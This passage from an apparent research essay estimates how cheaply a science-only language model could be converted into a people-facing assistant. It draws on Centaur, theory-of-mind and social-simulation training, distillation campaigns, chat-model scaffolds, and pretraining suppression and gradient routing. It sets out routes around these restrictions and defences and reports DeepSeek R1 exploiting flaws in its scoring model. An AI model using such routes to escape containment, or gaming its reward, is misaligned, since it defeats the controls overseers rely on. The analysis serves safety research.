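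Such fragments reduce the fine-tuning needed for conversion because the model has already learned something from them. OpenAI did not measure how much less French text GPT-2 would have needed in fine-tuning as a result, but Marosi and Antal's chess models needed much less later training when their initial training had included even a little of the otherwise withheld signal.

People who build historical models know how hard it is to remove the last fragments of later text. Luo and colleagues had to strip library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and editors' credits from scans of books that were themselves old enough to include. They mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still outputs "Digitized by Google". Developers of historical models can at least filter by date, but no such clear rule separates technical writing from writing about people. A developer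 who deleted every paper with a joke, a dedication or a worked example about a shopkeeper would lose a good deal of science.

### Models without any language

The training data for models of proteins, DNA or chess may not contain even stray passages of ordinary language. The vocabulary would have to be replaced, so a conversion could reuse only the layers between input and output, including any general methods of processing sequences they had learned.

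Those habits seem to help little. In experiments by Stern and colleagues, the benefit of training on abstract patterns disappeared once the models had plenty of ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) concluded that training on strings of brackets before several languages, including English, Czech and Finnish, does not always help. No one seems to have tried this with a large protein model, which is trained on much richer data than brackets. It might do better, though there is no particular reason to expect the grammar of proteins to resemble that of English.

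Speech recognition shows how much a model's performance can depend on pretraining on the right kind of data. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) trained existing speech models on 82 hours of recordings in a new language, then repeated the training with the same designs but random starting weights. The models that started from random weights ended 60 to 77 points behind, and one of them still got stuck repeating itself on 1,145 of 1,250 test clips. Better settings would have helped somewhat, but 82 hours is far too little to learn speech recognition from scratch, and almost everything the existing models got right came from their pretraining on other languages.

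A protein model has not been trained on any human language, so it would start in much the same position as the models with random weights. Converting it would cost about as much as training a new language model of the same size. At talkie's scale, that means tens of thousands of dollars for a model close to GPT-2 XL. Anyone who wanted both abilities would do better to keep the protein model unchanged and connect it to an existing language model.

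## Learning to predict and respond to people

A model can know a lot about human life and still be bad at predicting people. It might know the law on rental deposits but fail to notice that the tenant asking about it is afraid of the landlord. The law is the same for every tenant, so a model can learn it from reference works. A particular person's beliefs, desires and next actions depend on what that person has seen and been through, and a model has to infer them from indirect signs. Kumar and Garrabrant most wanted to leave out the ability to make these inferences.

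Developers can train a model to predict and respond to people using records of people's choices, dialogue, ratings of answers, or rewards for doing well in social tasks. With one small exception, the experiments in this section began with general language models already trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people. The amount of training they used is therefore a minimum for a restricted scientific model, which would also have to learn some of what those models had already learned from that writing.

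### Centaur and records of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the records of 160 psychology experiments to create Centaur. They rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and each choice in turn. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees of different shapes in two gardens and learn from the points they win. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in about 254 million tokens. They trained the model to predict the choices but not the text around them.

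The researchers kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, 0.15% as many. This took about five days on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip than the H100. Even at the H100 price of $4 an hour, the training would cost less than $500. Paying 60,000 participants would cost far more, but other researchers had already run the experiments, and anyone can now download the data as Psych-101.

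Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training and tested the model on their choices. The table shows the average losses converted into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made. The last three rows cover experiments that were entirely absent from the training data.

| Test | Llama before fine-tuning | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 56% | 64% |
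| A familiar task with a new cover story | 53% | 60% |
| A gambling game with three options instead of two | 54% | 66% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 15% | 19% |

The specialised models that psychologists had built for individual experiments scored about 57% on the new participants. Llama nearly matched them before it was trained on any of the records. Some of that performance came from pretraining, and some came from having the earlier choices in each session as input, so that it could continue the pattern. A restricted scientific model could also use the earlier choices, but it would benefit much less from pretraining.

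### What Centaur learned from the records

Several critics think that Centaur mostly learned to continue patterns of choices. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best, or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four, although a model that followed the order would have answered J throughout. When they deleted everything except the letters people had pressed, it still beat the specialised models on two. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the earlier choices instead, and Centaur fell behind the specialised models on some tasks.

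Centaur still did best with the original text, so it was using some of the task information. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one game, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the two swap. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting a player's next choice, but when it played alone it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The two results are compatible because people usually repeat their last choice. A rule that always predicts a repeat is right in most rounds, but a player who follows it never changes.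 (The player in this test was a simple learning formula, not a person.)

They also tested Centaur on a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left, and found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game and won about as much as they did.

This matters for a conversion because an assistant rarely has a hundred of a user's earlier choices to continue from. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) raises another common objection, that Centaur leads toward a model of behaviour without cognition. That is a serious complaint in psychology, but it matters less here because a system can manipulate someone using good enough predictions, even without a correct theory of the mind.

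*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, found that Centaur's advantage carried over to further tasks it had not trained on, with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The new tasks also contain sequences of choices, so this doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the shortcut. The study also gave other models details about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. These details barely changed how well the models predicted that participant, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, so the models were still predicting people in general.

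### Dialogue and ratings

Dialogue contains a different kind of evidence, because guessing a speaker's mood, aims and beliefs helps to predict their next line, even though the text rarely mentions these. The main limitation is that dialogue records what people say, including what they say they will do, and they often act differently.

General models seem to learn to predict and respond to people mostly in pretraining. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) compares pretrained models with their chat versions at writing a human user's next message. On a 0-to-1 scale of how closely a set of generated messages resembles a set of real ones, the larger pretrained models scored 0.95–0.97, and the chat versions scored substantially lower. In one test, the model played a traveller with a list of private preferences, and a travel assistant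 opened by asking how the traveller was. The real person and a pretrained model both said they were fine. The chat version said it was good and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating.

The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found the same pattern in the records of 208,021 participants. Chat training made models worse at predicting people's choices in almost every comparison. The effect is small but larger in newer models, rising from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. If pretraining supplies the ability and chat training slightly erodes it, the usual methods of making an assistant will not give that ability to a restricted model, which would first need training on a great deal of ordinary conversation and storytelling.

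Ratings of answers teach a model what people approve of, which is easier to learn than what they will do. The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Contractors then preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the models had learned more than the tastes of a few people. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's pretraining, or about $19,000 at the usual rate.

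A small amount of preference data can greatly change how people judge a model's answers. But GPT-3 had already trained on books, Wikipedia and much of the web, so it could produce some good answers for the rankings to reinforce. The rankings also contain little information about the people who made them, because each one records which answer someone preferred but not whether they found it kinder, clearer or more accurate. A restricted model could learn from such data to sound considerate without getting much better at working out what is troubling someone.

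### Training models to reason about beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind", and often test it with short stories. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Noor, who fills a jug with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a colleague who didn't hear the order swaps it for almond milk. To predict what Noor will do, a model has to keep her belief separate from the truth. A program can mark the answers, which makes these questions suitable for reinforcement learning, where the model tries many answers and training makes the correct ones more likely.

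An early test gave no evidence that this teaches a general skill. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, and trained it on 900 questions from each of up to three test sets. On one set, about who knows what in a conversation, accuracy rose from 27% to 92%. On OpenToM, a set kept out of training, the seven trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model. The results on a third set were suspicious because the trained model got 94% of the hardest questions right but only 73% of the easiest. The hardest questions ask what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks.

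Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that this happens because the answer in that set is nearly always the place where the object was when the first character in the chain left the room. Following this rule answers 99% of the harder questions correctly without reasoning about beliefs. They found shortcuts in four of the eight test sets they checked. Training the same Qwen model on one of the four raised its accuracy there from 62% to about 95%, but lowered its accuracy on another from 44% to about 35%.

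They then trained the model on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcut, and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. Some of the improvement carried over to sets it had not trained on:

| Test set | Before training | After reinforcement learning on OpenToM |
|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

ExploreToM is one of the four sets with shortcuts, so the gain there is hard to interpret. The remaining gain is three points on a new test without shortcuts, compared with 43 points on the familiar one. Fine-tuning on the correct answers without written reasoning lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%.

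Oh and colleagues reported more success. They trained models to write a short rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes the jug holds oat milk, she will use it. This beat free reasoning by about seven points on average. But the test questions came from the same four sets as the training questions, and the advantage was largest on the two sets in which Zhong and colleagues had found shortcuts.

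This kind of training probably costs only tens of dollars in computation for a 7-billion-parameter model. So far it has mostly taught models to pass particular tests, even when the models could already understand everyday situations, such as a story about a café. A restricted model might first have to learn why a café customer would object to being served the wrong milk.

### Practice in simulated conversations

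Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for how a whole conversation turns out. In the simulator Sotopia, models play characters with private goals, and a judge scores how well each character does. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) describes a method that scores each remark separately, since a good remark can occur in a conversation that fails. A model trained this way scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving goals in the harder scenarios, well ahead of earlier methods. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every character. Both projects started from Qwen2.5-7B.

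These methods need no human ratings because other models act as judges, so the trained model learns what another model rates as likely to work on people. In *One Model, All Roles*, GPT-5 scores the character's goal as well as things like keeping secrets, the effect on the relationship and financial gain. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and GPT-4o as the conversation partner. Its test scenarios are separate from the training ones, which is a fair check on memorisation, but they come from the same simulator and no real person takes part.

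A restricted model could learn from the same judges, but early training might be difficult because a model that cannot hold a conversation would earn few rewards. This method is the most worrying of the four for safety because it directly rewards a model for achieving its goals through conversation.

### Separating fine-tuning from pretraining

One small experiment did use a model trained on no text about people. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model with 10 million parameters only on a million sums. They fitted a simple statistical formula to predict, from the model's internal activity, how often people choose one gamble over another. The formula explained 70.8% of the variation in people's choices across thousands of gambles. The same method explained 21.0% with an untrained copy of the model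 and 66.2% with Llama 3 70B when it was given descriptions of the gambles.

For simple gambles, a model trained on no text about people did at least as well as one trained on a great deal of it. The researchers used human data only to fit the formula. This is a favourable case because choosing between gambles is largely arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that such a model could predict how someone will react to an insult. But it suggests that a good scientific model might need little extra data to predict some kinds of human behaviour.

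Zhu and colleagues recommend removing parts of the pretraining data to find out where such abilities come from. For a restricted scientific model, the most useful version would compare two matched models, as in the single-subject experiments, one trained only on technical material and the other on the same material plus ordinary writing. Researchers would check that the two are about equally good at science, then fine-tune both on the same behavioural data, consisting of Psych-101, rated answers and belief stories without known shortcuts. Regular tests would show whether the restricted model reaches a given score and, if so, how many more tokens it needs.

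The tests should include new people, new tasks and the critics' checks: hiding the earlier choices, changing the instructions and letting the model act alone. A third model could help show whether the restricted model lacks facts or hasn't learned to predict people. It would be trained on encyclopedias and manuals as well as the technical material, but not on fiction, letters or conversations. If it did no better than the restricted model, missing facts would probably not be the main obstacle.

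Pretraining each 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would cost about $14,000, and one pass through Psych-101 would add about $36. The main risk is that models this small would all do badly. Binz and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur did worse on unfamiliar experiments than the large version. A small difference between two weak models would prove little, as with talkie's software repairs.

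If the restricted model caught up after a few hundred million tokens, adding the ability to predict people would cost tens of dollars for a model of this size. If it learned only to continue patterns of choices, conversion would have to begin with training on ordinary writing, probably billions of tokens.

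## Borrowing from assistants that already exist

OpenAI had to pay contractors for InstructGPT's training answers because in 2022 it had no good assistant to copy. Anyone converting a restricted scientific model today can have an existing assistant write the example answers and judge the model's attempts. They can also leave the scientific model's weights unchanged and put an existing assistant between it and the user.

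### How a teacher's answers become training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest token by token. The computation for fine-tuning costs the same as it would with answers written by people, but the developer saves money on the answers, which can cost a cent each, by not paying contractors to write them.

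A developer who can download the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including the tokens it did not choose:

loss = −sum over all tokens v of (teacher's probability of v × log of student's probability of v)

A teacher model's probabilities for the next word, such as 60% for "rent" and 30% for "lease", give the student more information than the word "rent" alone. The simple form of training on these probabilities requires both models to use the same list of tokens, and a model whose vocabulary comes from physics papers would not share one with any chat model. Written answers avoid this problem because the student can split them into its own tokens.

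*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists other jobs a teacher model can do during training. The teacher can invent tasks, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the student's attempts, as Claude did for talkie.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early example is Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind test judged by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and covered only single answers, but Alpaca made the low price of this method widely known. GALPACA's developers later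 reused the same examples.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. CNAS cites an estimate that R1's own fine-tuning set held 6.4 billion tokens. If the smaller models trained on the same amount, one pass would cost about $900 in computation for a 7-billion-parameter model and $4,100 for a 32-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the 32-billion-parameter model would have cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000.

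According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students did better than small models it tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. This is probably because a weak model rarely succeeds and so earns few rewards. A restricted model would have the same problem in simulated conversations, and it too could start from a teacher's examples.

By 2026, a student model could use a teacher's knowledge without having its weights changed. In *D-Skill* (2026), one model compares the teacher's and the student's attempts at the same task and notes what the student should have done. These lessons are then merged into a document, which the student reads before each new task. Preparing the document from 99 spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna closed 83.4% of the gap to its teacher on a spreadsheet test. On ALFWorld, a text game about household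 chores, the same method closed 94.6%. Luna also remained much cheaper to run than the teacher, at about a third of a cent per spreadsheet task. But Luna was already a general assistant and only needed guidance on doing the tasks better, while a restricted model might first need to learn the basic concepts involved.

### DeepSeek's conversion of its own reasoning model

DeepSeek also moved in-house from a narrow technical model to an assistant. It first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also poor at writing and general questions.

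To make R1, DeepSeek began again with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a mixture of technical and other tasks, and more reinforcement learning. For the general tasks, it used its existing assistant, DeepSeek-V3. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in shuffled order, and DeepSeek trained a scoring model for helpfulness on the 66,000 pairs where the preference was clear. Only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning used general instructions and these scores, because with more steps the model started to exploit flaws in the scoring.

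R1-Zero is much easier to convert into an assistant than a restricted scientific model. It started from V3's pretrained base, which was trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and became somewhat less useful for conversation only during later, narrower training. DeepSeek's experience suggests that technical reinforcement learning does not make a model hard to turn into an assistant, but provides little evidence about models whose pretraining was also narrow.

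### Copying on an industrial scale

In 2026 American developers reported that competitors were distilling their models without permission and in enormous quantities. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The counts in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) were far higher:

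| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

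The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CNAS cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges from February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is more than 20 times the estimate for R1's whole fine-tuning set. If Alibaba's exchanges were about as long, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to pretrain a fairly large model.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made the same complaint in a joint advisory, which named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, dating back to early July, to extract the reasoning that its models leave out of their final answers.

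Most of these figures come from companies that sell competing products, and the exchanges they count were not necessarily all used for training. It is unclear how much the copying helped. CNAS considers the copying a serious threat, but says that measuring its effect properly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers copied those skills or because they prioritized them.

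The campaigns mostly sought programming, tool use and reasoning, where the teacher was ahead. Someone converting a scientific model would mostly want examples of ordinary conversation, and would need far fewer of them. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, collecting as many answers as Alpaca used would take about 25 minutes.

This limits how well defences against copying can prevent conversion. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* mentions that OpenAI looks for patterns such as users generating large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. That could seriously hurt a company trying to match the best models. But 1% of Alibaba's total would still be 1.5 million exchanges, and anyone content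 with a slightly older teacher can download one and generate answers without an account.

### What the student inherits

Distillation reliably copies style. Alpaca's answers were short because its teacher's were, and talkie similarly acquired modern numbered lists. Skills whose answers a program can check also transfer well if the student is already capable. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) tested two of R1's students on six kinds of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 100% on syllogisms and logic problems but only 52.8% on a task labelled "intuitive", on which the 32-billion-parameter student scored 77.8%. Some of this difference presumably comes from differences in the students' knowledge before distillation.

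Facts pass from teacher to student only if they appear in the teacher's answers. Alpaca could still name Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, decades after it had ceased to be, even though its teacher could give the correct answer. Fifty thousand answers cover a tiny part of everyday life, and repeating them is a poor substitute for adding new ones. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), students trained on a total of about 200,000 tokens of a teacher's material. When the total came from repeating a small set about 12 times, the students became worse at predicting answers to questions, and the largest student worsened most. With nine times as much distinct material and the same total training, all of them improved, but only on new questions from the same source as the training data. They still did worse than before training on two other question sets.

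Repetition may do more harm when a student is learning facts than when it is learning how to answer. This could explain the apparent contradiction with Zhou and colleagues, who got a good assistant after going through their 1,000 examples 15 times. Their raters judged whole answers, while the later study measured the probability that students gave to the correct ones.

Anthropic warns that distilling its models transfers their general reasoning but not their safeguards. In the company's research, a distilled model could be more helpful with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The report gives no figures for this, and Anthropic has an interest in discouraging distillation. If Anthropic is right, someone who distils an assistant into a scientific model would transfer its conversational ability without much of its caution, and would have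 to train the caution separately.

Chat assistants are also a poor source of training data on how people behave. Kang and colleagues attribute this to chat training, which favors one consistent voice. To teach a model how people behave, it would therefore be better to generate the imaginary people with a downloaded pretrained model and the assistant's replies with a chat model. Real conversations, where available, would be better than either model for the people's side.

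### Putting the missing material in the input

A model can sometimes use information it never learned if a scaffold puts that information in the input. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with the models that had resisted fine-tuning on biology related to biothreats. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the abstract was in the input.

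Extra training that disrupts a model's processing of the subject made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts. No defence in the study, including this one, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can search for a dangerous fact may not need a model to repeat it. They also suggest that a developer that keeps its weights private could give the model access to the withheld documents for trusted users only.

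The test was easy in one important respect, because the filtered models had lost less than a tenth of their training documents and kept enough general biology to interpret the abstract. A model trained on physics papers could probably find the notice period in a tenancy agreement placed in its input. But it might not be able to infer why the notice period matters to a tenant with a new baby, and no single document would supply all the background it would need.

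In 2023 Tom Davidson and three co-authors tried to measure how much a finished model gains from improvements of this kind. Their survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covered tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have improved the model equally:

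compute-equivalent gain = computation needed to match the improved model without the improvement ÷ computation actually used to train it

Most of the improvements examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

More recent gains can be just as large for the resources used. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each competition problem several times and took the most common answer, accuracy on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, with no change to the weights. *D-Skill* closed most of the gap between two current models for a few dollars. Neither result is expressed in equivalent computation, so they do not directly update the 2023 figures.

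The measure is hard to apply to what a restricted scientific model learns outside its science. It compares an improvement with more training of the same kind, and no amount of further training on physics would teach a model about family life as well as a chat partner or a collection of documents would. The equivalent gain for that ability would be enormous or meaningless. The ordinary figures might well apply to the model's scientific abilities.

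### Two models working as one assistant

Suppose someone has a restricted scientific model and downloads an ordinary chat model to put in front of it. A woman writes that her 84-year-old father lives alone in a top-floor flat that reaches 32°C on summer evenings. He refuses air conditioning because of the noise. She asks what she can do.

The chat model gets the size and direction of the windows from her, then sends the scientific model a problem that mentions no people: find the quietest ways to lower the evening temperature of a room with a west-facing window of three square metres. The scientific model calculates that if sunlight delivers 500 watts per square metre and the glass lets 60% through, the window admits 900 watts. A curtain inside might reduce this to 600 watts, and a shutter outside to 100. The scientific model also calculates when the outdoor air will be cool enough for opening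 the windows to help. The chat model turns this into two or three sentences about shutters and night air, and adds a suggestion that she check on him during a heatwave.

The chat model gives this pair conversational form, everyday knowledge and a fairly stable character from the start. The pair can also search or send messages if the chat model can. The scientific model needs no new training, so its owner doesn't risk damaging its scientific abilities. The woman would probably think she was dealing with one assistant.

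But the chat model is now the weak point. If it leaves out a detail, the scientific model will give a correct answer to the wrong problem. The chat model may also be unable to tell whether a difficult answer is right, and it can drop a qualification while making the answer easier to read. The scientific model could check the explanation for technical errors before the woman sees it, but it couldn't judge whether the explanation is tactful.

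A harder failure occurs when the best technical answer depends on the person. The father may not lower a shutter every day. He may keep the windows shut at night because he is afraid of burglars, or mention noise when he is really worried about the bill. The chat model might suggest any of these possibilities without accounting for how it changes the ranking of the options. The scientific model can calculate that the ranking depends on the shutter being down by noon, but it can't estimate how likely an 84-year-old man is to lower it by then.

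The two models can make up for some of this by exchanging more messages. The scientific model could return the assumptions that most affect its answer, and the chat model could ask the woman about them. This works for "the shutter is down by noon", which is a physical condition, but not for considerations that never enter the calculation, such as that the father would feel humiliated if his daughter arranged everything without asking.

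Some technical work requires predicting human behaviour at every step. To design Kumar and Garrabrant's transit network, a scientific model might compare a million layouts, each of which changes how passengers travel, and ask the chat model to predict their behaviour every time. If each prediction cost as much as one of Luna's spreadsheet tasks, the total would be about $3,500, which is affordable. But the scientific model would then be searching for designs that score well according to a model of people, which is close to what the restriction was supposed to prevent. Limiting the two models to one exchange per question preserves much more of the restriction and lets engineers read everything that passes between them.

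No experiment has tested such a pair with a science-only model. The nearest evidence is from Kang and colleagues, who combined two language models to imitate people in dialogue. A pretrained model proposed several replies, and a chat model picked one without changing its wording. This combination gave the best overall results in their experiments. A chat model could also choose, from several technical solutions, the one a particular user is most likely to carry out. But it couldn't choose a solution that the scientific model never proposed, and Kang and colleagues' two models shared far more knowledge than this pair would.

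### If developers stopped making assistants

Borrowing is possible only if somebody has already made general assistants. Some argue that if every developer agreed to build only restricted scientific models, teacher models and chat partners would become scarce and conversion would become expensive again.

The agreement would have to deal with what people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues begin *Deep Ignorance* with a warning from an earlier *International AI Safety Report* that no one can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public. The same is true of datasets. Stanford's 52,000 examples fit in a small file, and the models trained on R1's outputs fit on an ordinary hard drive. Government bans and website takedowns would deter many companies, but probably not someone who already had a copy.

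Some of what survived would be more useful than the rest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the public datasets that other groups built to reproduce R1's students. These consist mainly of mathematics and programming problems, which a scientific model needs least. The older general collections better match what it lacks, but a student trained on Alpaca's examples would pick up the habits of an assistant from early 2023.

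These materials would also age at different speeds. Taking turns, explaining things simply and noticing that someone is upset should stay useful for decades. Laws, prices and software change much faster, so an assistant that isn't updated would soon give bad advice about them. Its owner could put recent documents in its input or continue its pretraining on newer text. The Hebrew project suggests that even extensive continued pretraining of a 24-billion-parameter model costs about $71,000 in computation.

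Even if every existing assistant and dataset disappeared, people could still write the examples. If a careful answer took an hour and the writer earned $50 an hour, a set of 1,000, the number Zhou and colleagues used, would cost $50,000. That is a hundred times what Stanford paid for its much larger set, but any company that could train an advanced scientific model could easily afford it. Sources of everyday knowledge would be less affected, since books, letters and forums would still exist.

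A shortage of new assistants would matter more for the two-model arrangement. After ten years without any, the scientific models might be producing results that an old chat model could not interpret or explain. The owners of the scientific models would then have a stronger reason to fine-tune them to talk to people directly.

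## Training methods that raise the cost

A developer who wants a scientific model to stay restricted can leave writing about people out of its training data, and can also train the model so that it takes longer to learn a missing subject afterwards. Several research groups have developed such training methods, but they have mostly tested them on subjects much narrower than ordinary life. The methods can only make the scientific model itself harder to convert. They don't prevent someone from putting an ordinary chat model in front of it, because that needs no fine-tuning.

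### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi combined filtering with training that works against the unwanted subject, which was again medicine. They ranked web pages by medical content and dropped the most medical ones, which held 20% of all the tokens. They used the most medical quarter of the dropped text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the actual next token of a medical page less likely.

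The table shows how many million tokens of medical research text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Pages filtered | Words filtered | Pages filtered, then RMU | Pages filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
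| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression raised the requirement about 20-fold in the largest model, but the resulting 2.09 million tokens are only 0.010% of what the model saw in pretraining. If each suppression step used as much text as an ordinary one, suppression added about 2% to the cost of a pretraining run worth roughly $420. It would then have cost the developer about $8 and raised an attacker's cost by four cents.

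Larger models would cost more to restore. If the number of tokens needed kept rising with model size at the same average rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 70 million tokens of medical text, which would cost around $140. This estimate extrapolates to a model a hundred times larger than any in the study, so it could be far off. But the computing cost would have to be about a thousand times higher to be much of an obstacle for a company.

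Predicting research papers may also be too easy a target. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, well past parity on predicting papers. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models trained with only page filtering, though by then they did as well as models trained with medical words filtered out.

Suppression had little effect on general text but somewhat worsened performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep. With suppression, the largest model's loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher with filtering alone. Starting suppression later in pretraining made medicine even slower to relearn, but in the 521-million-parameter model it also worsened performance on biology further.

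This side effect would be a bigger problem if the unwanted subject were people. Scientific papers share their grammar and most of their common words with novels and letters, so training a model to predict novels badly could make it worse at reading papers. A developer could instead suppress only the words that concern people. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed only medical words, they did somewhat less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but medicine became easier to relearn. This approach might also leave much of the model's knowledge of people intact, since a lot of it comes from predicting ordinary words such as "but" and "sorry".

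### Confining a subject to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can remove. In ordinary training, any piece of text can change any of the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the developer decides which weights each kind of text can change.

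The method that Shilov and colleagues used to remove biology is a version of this. They reserved a small group of weights in every layer for biology and treated the training text in three ways:

1. On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
2. On text labelled as something else, the reserved weights count as zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
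3. On unlabelled text, all the weights can change.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

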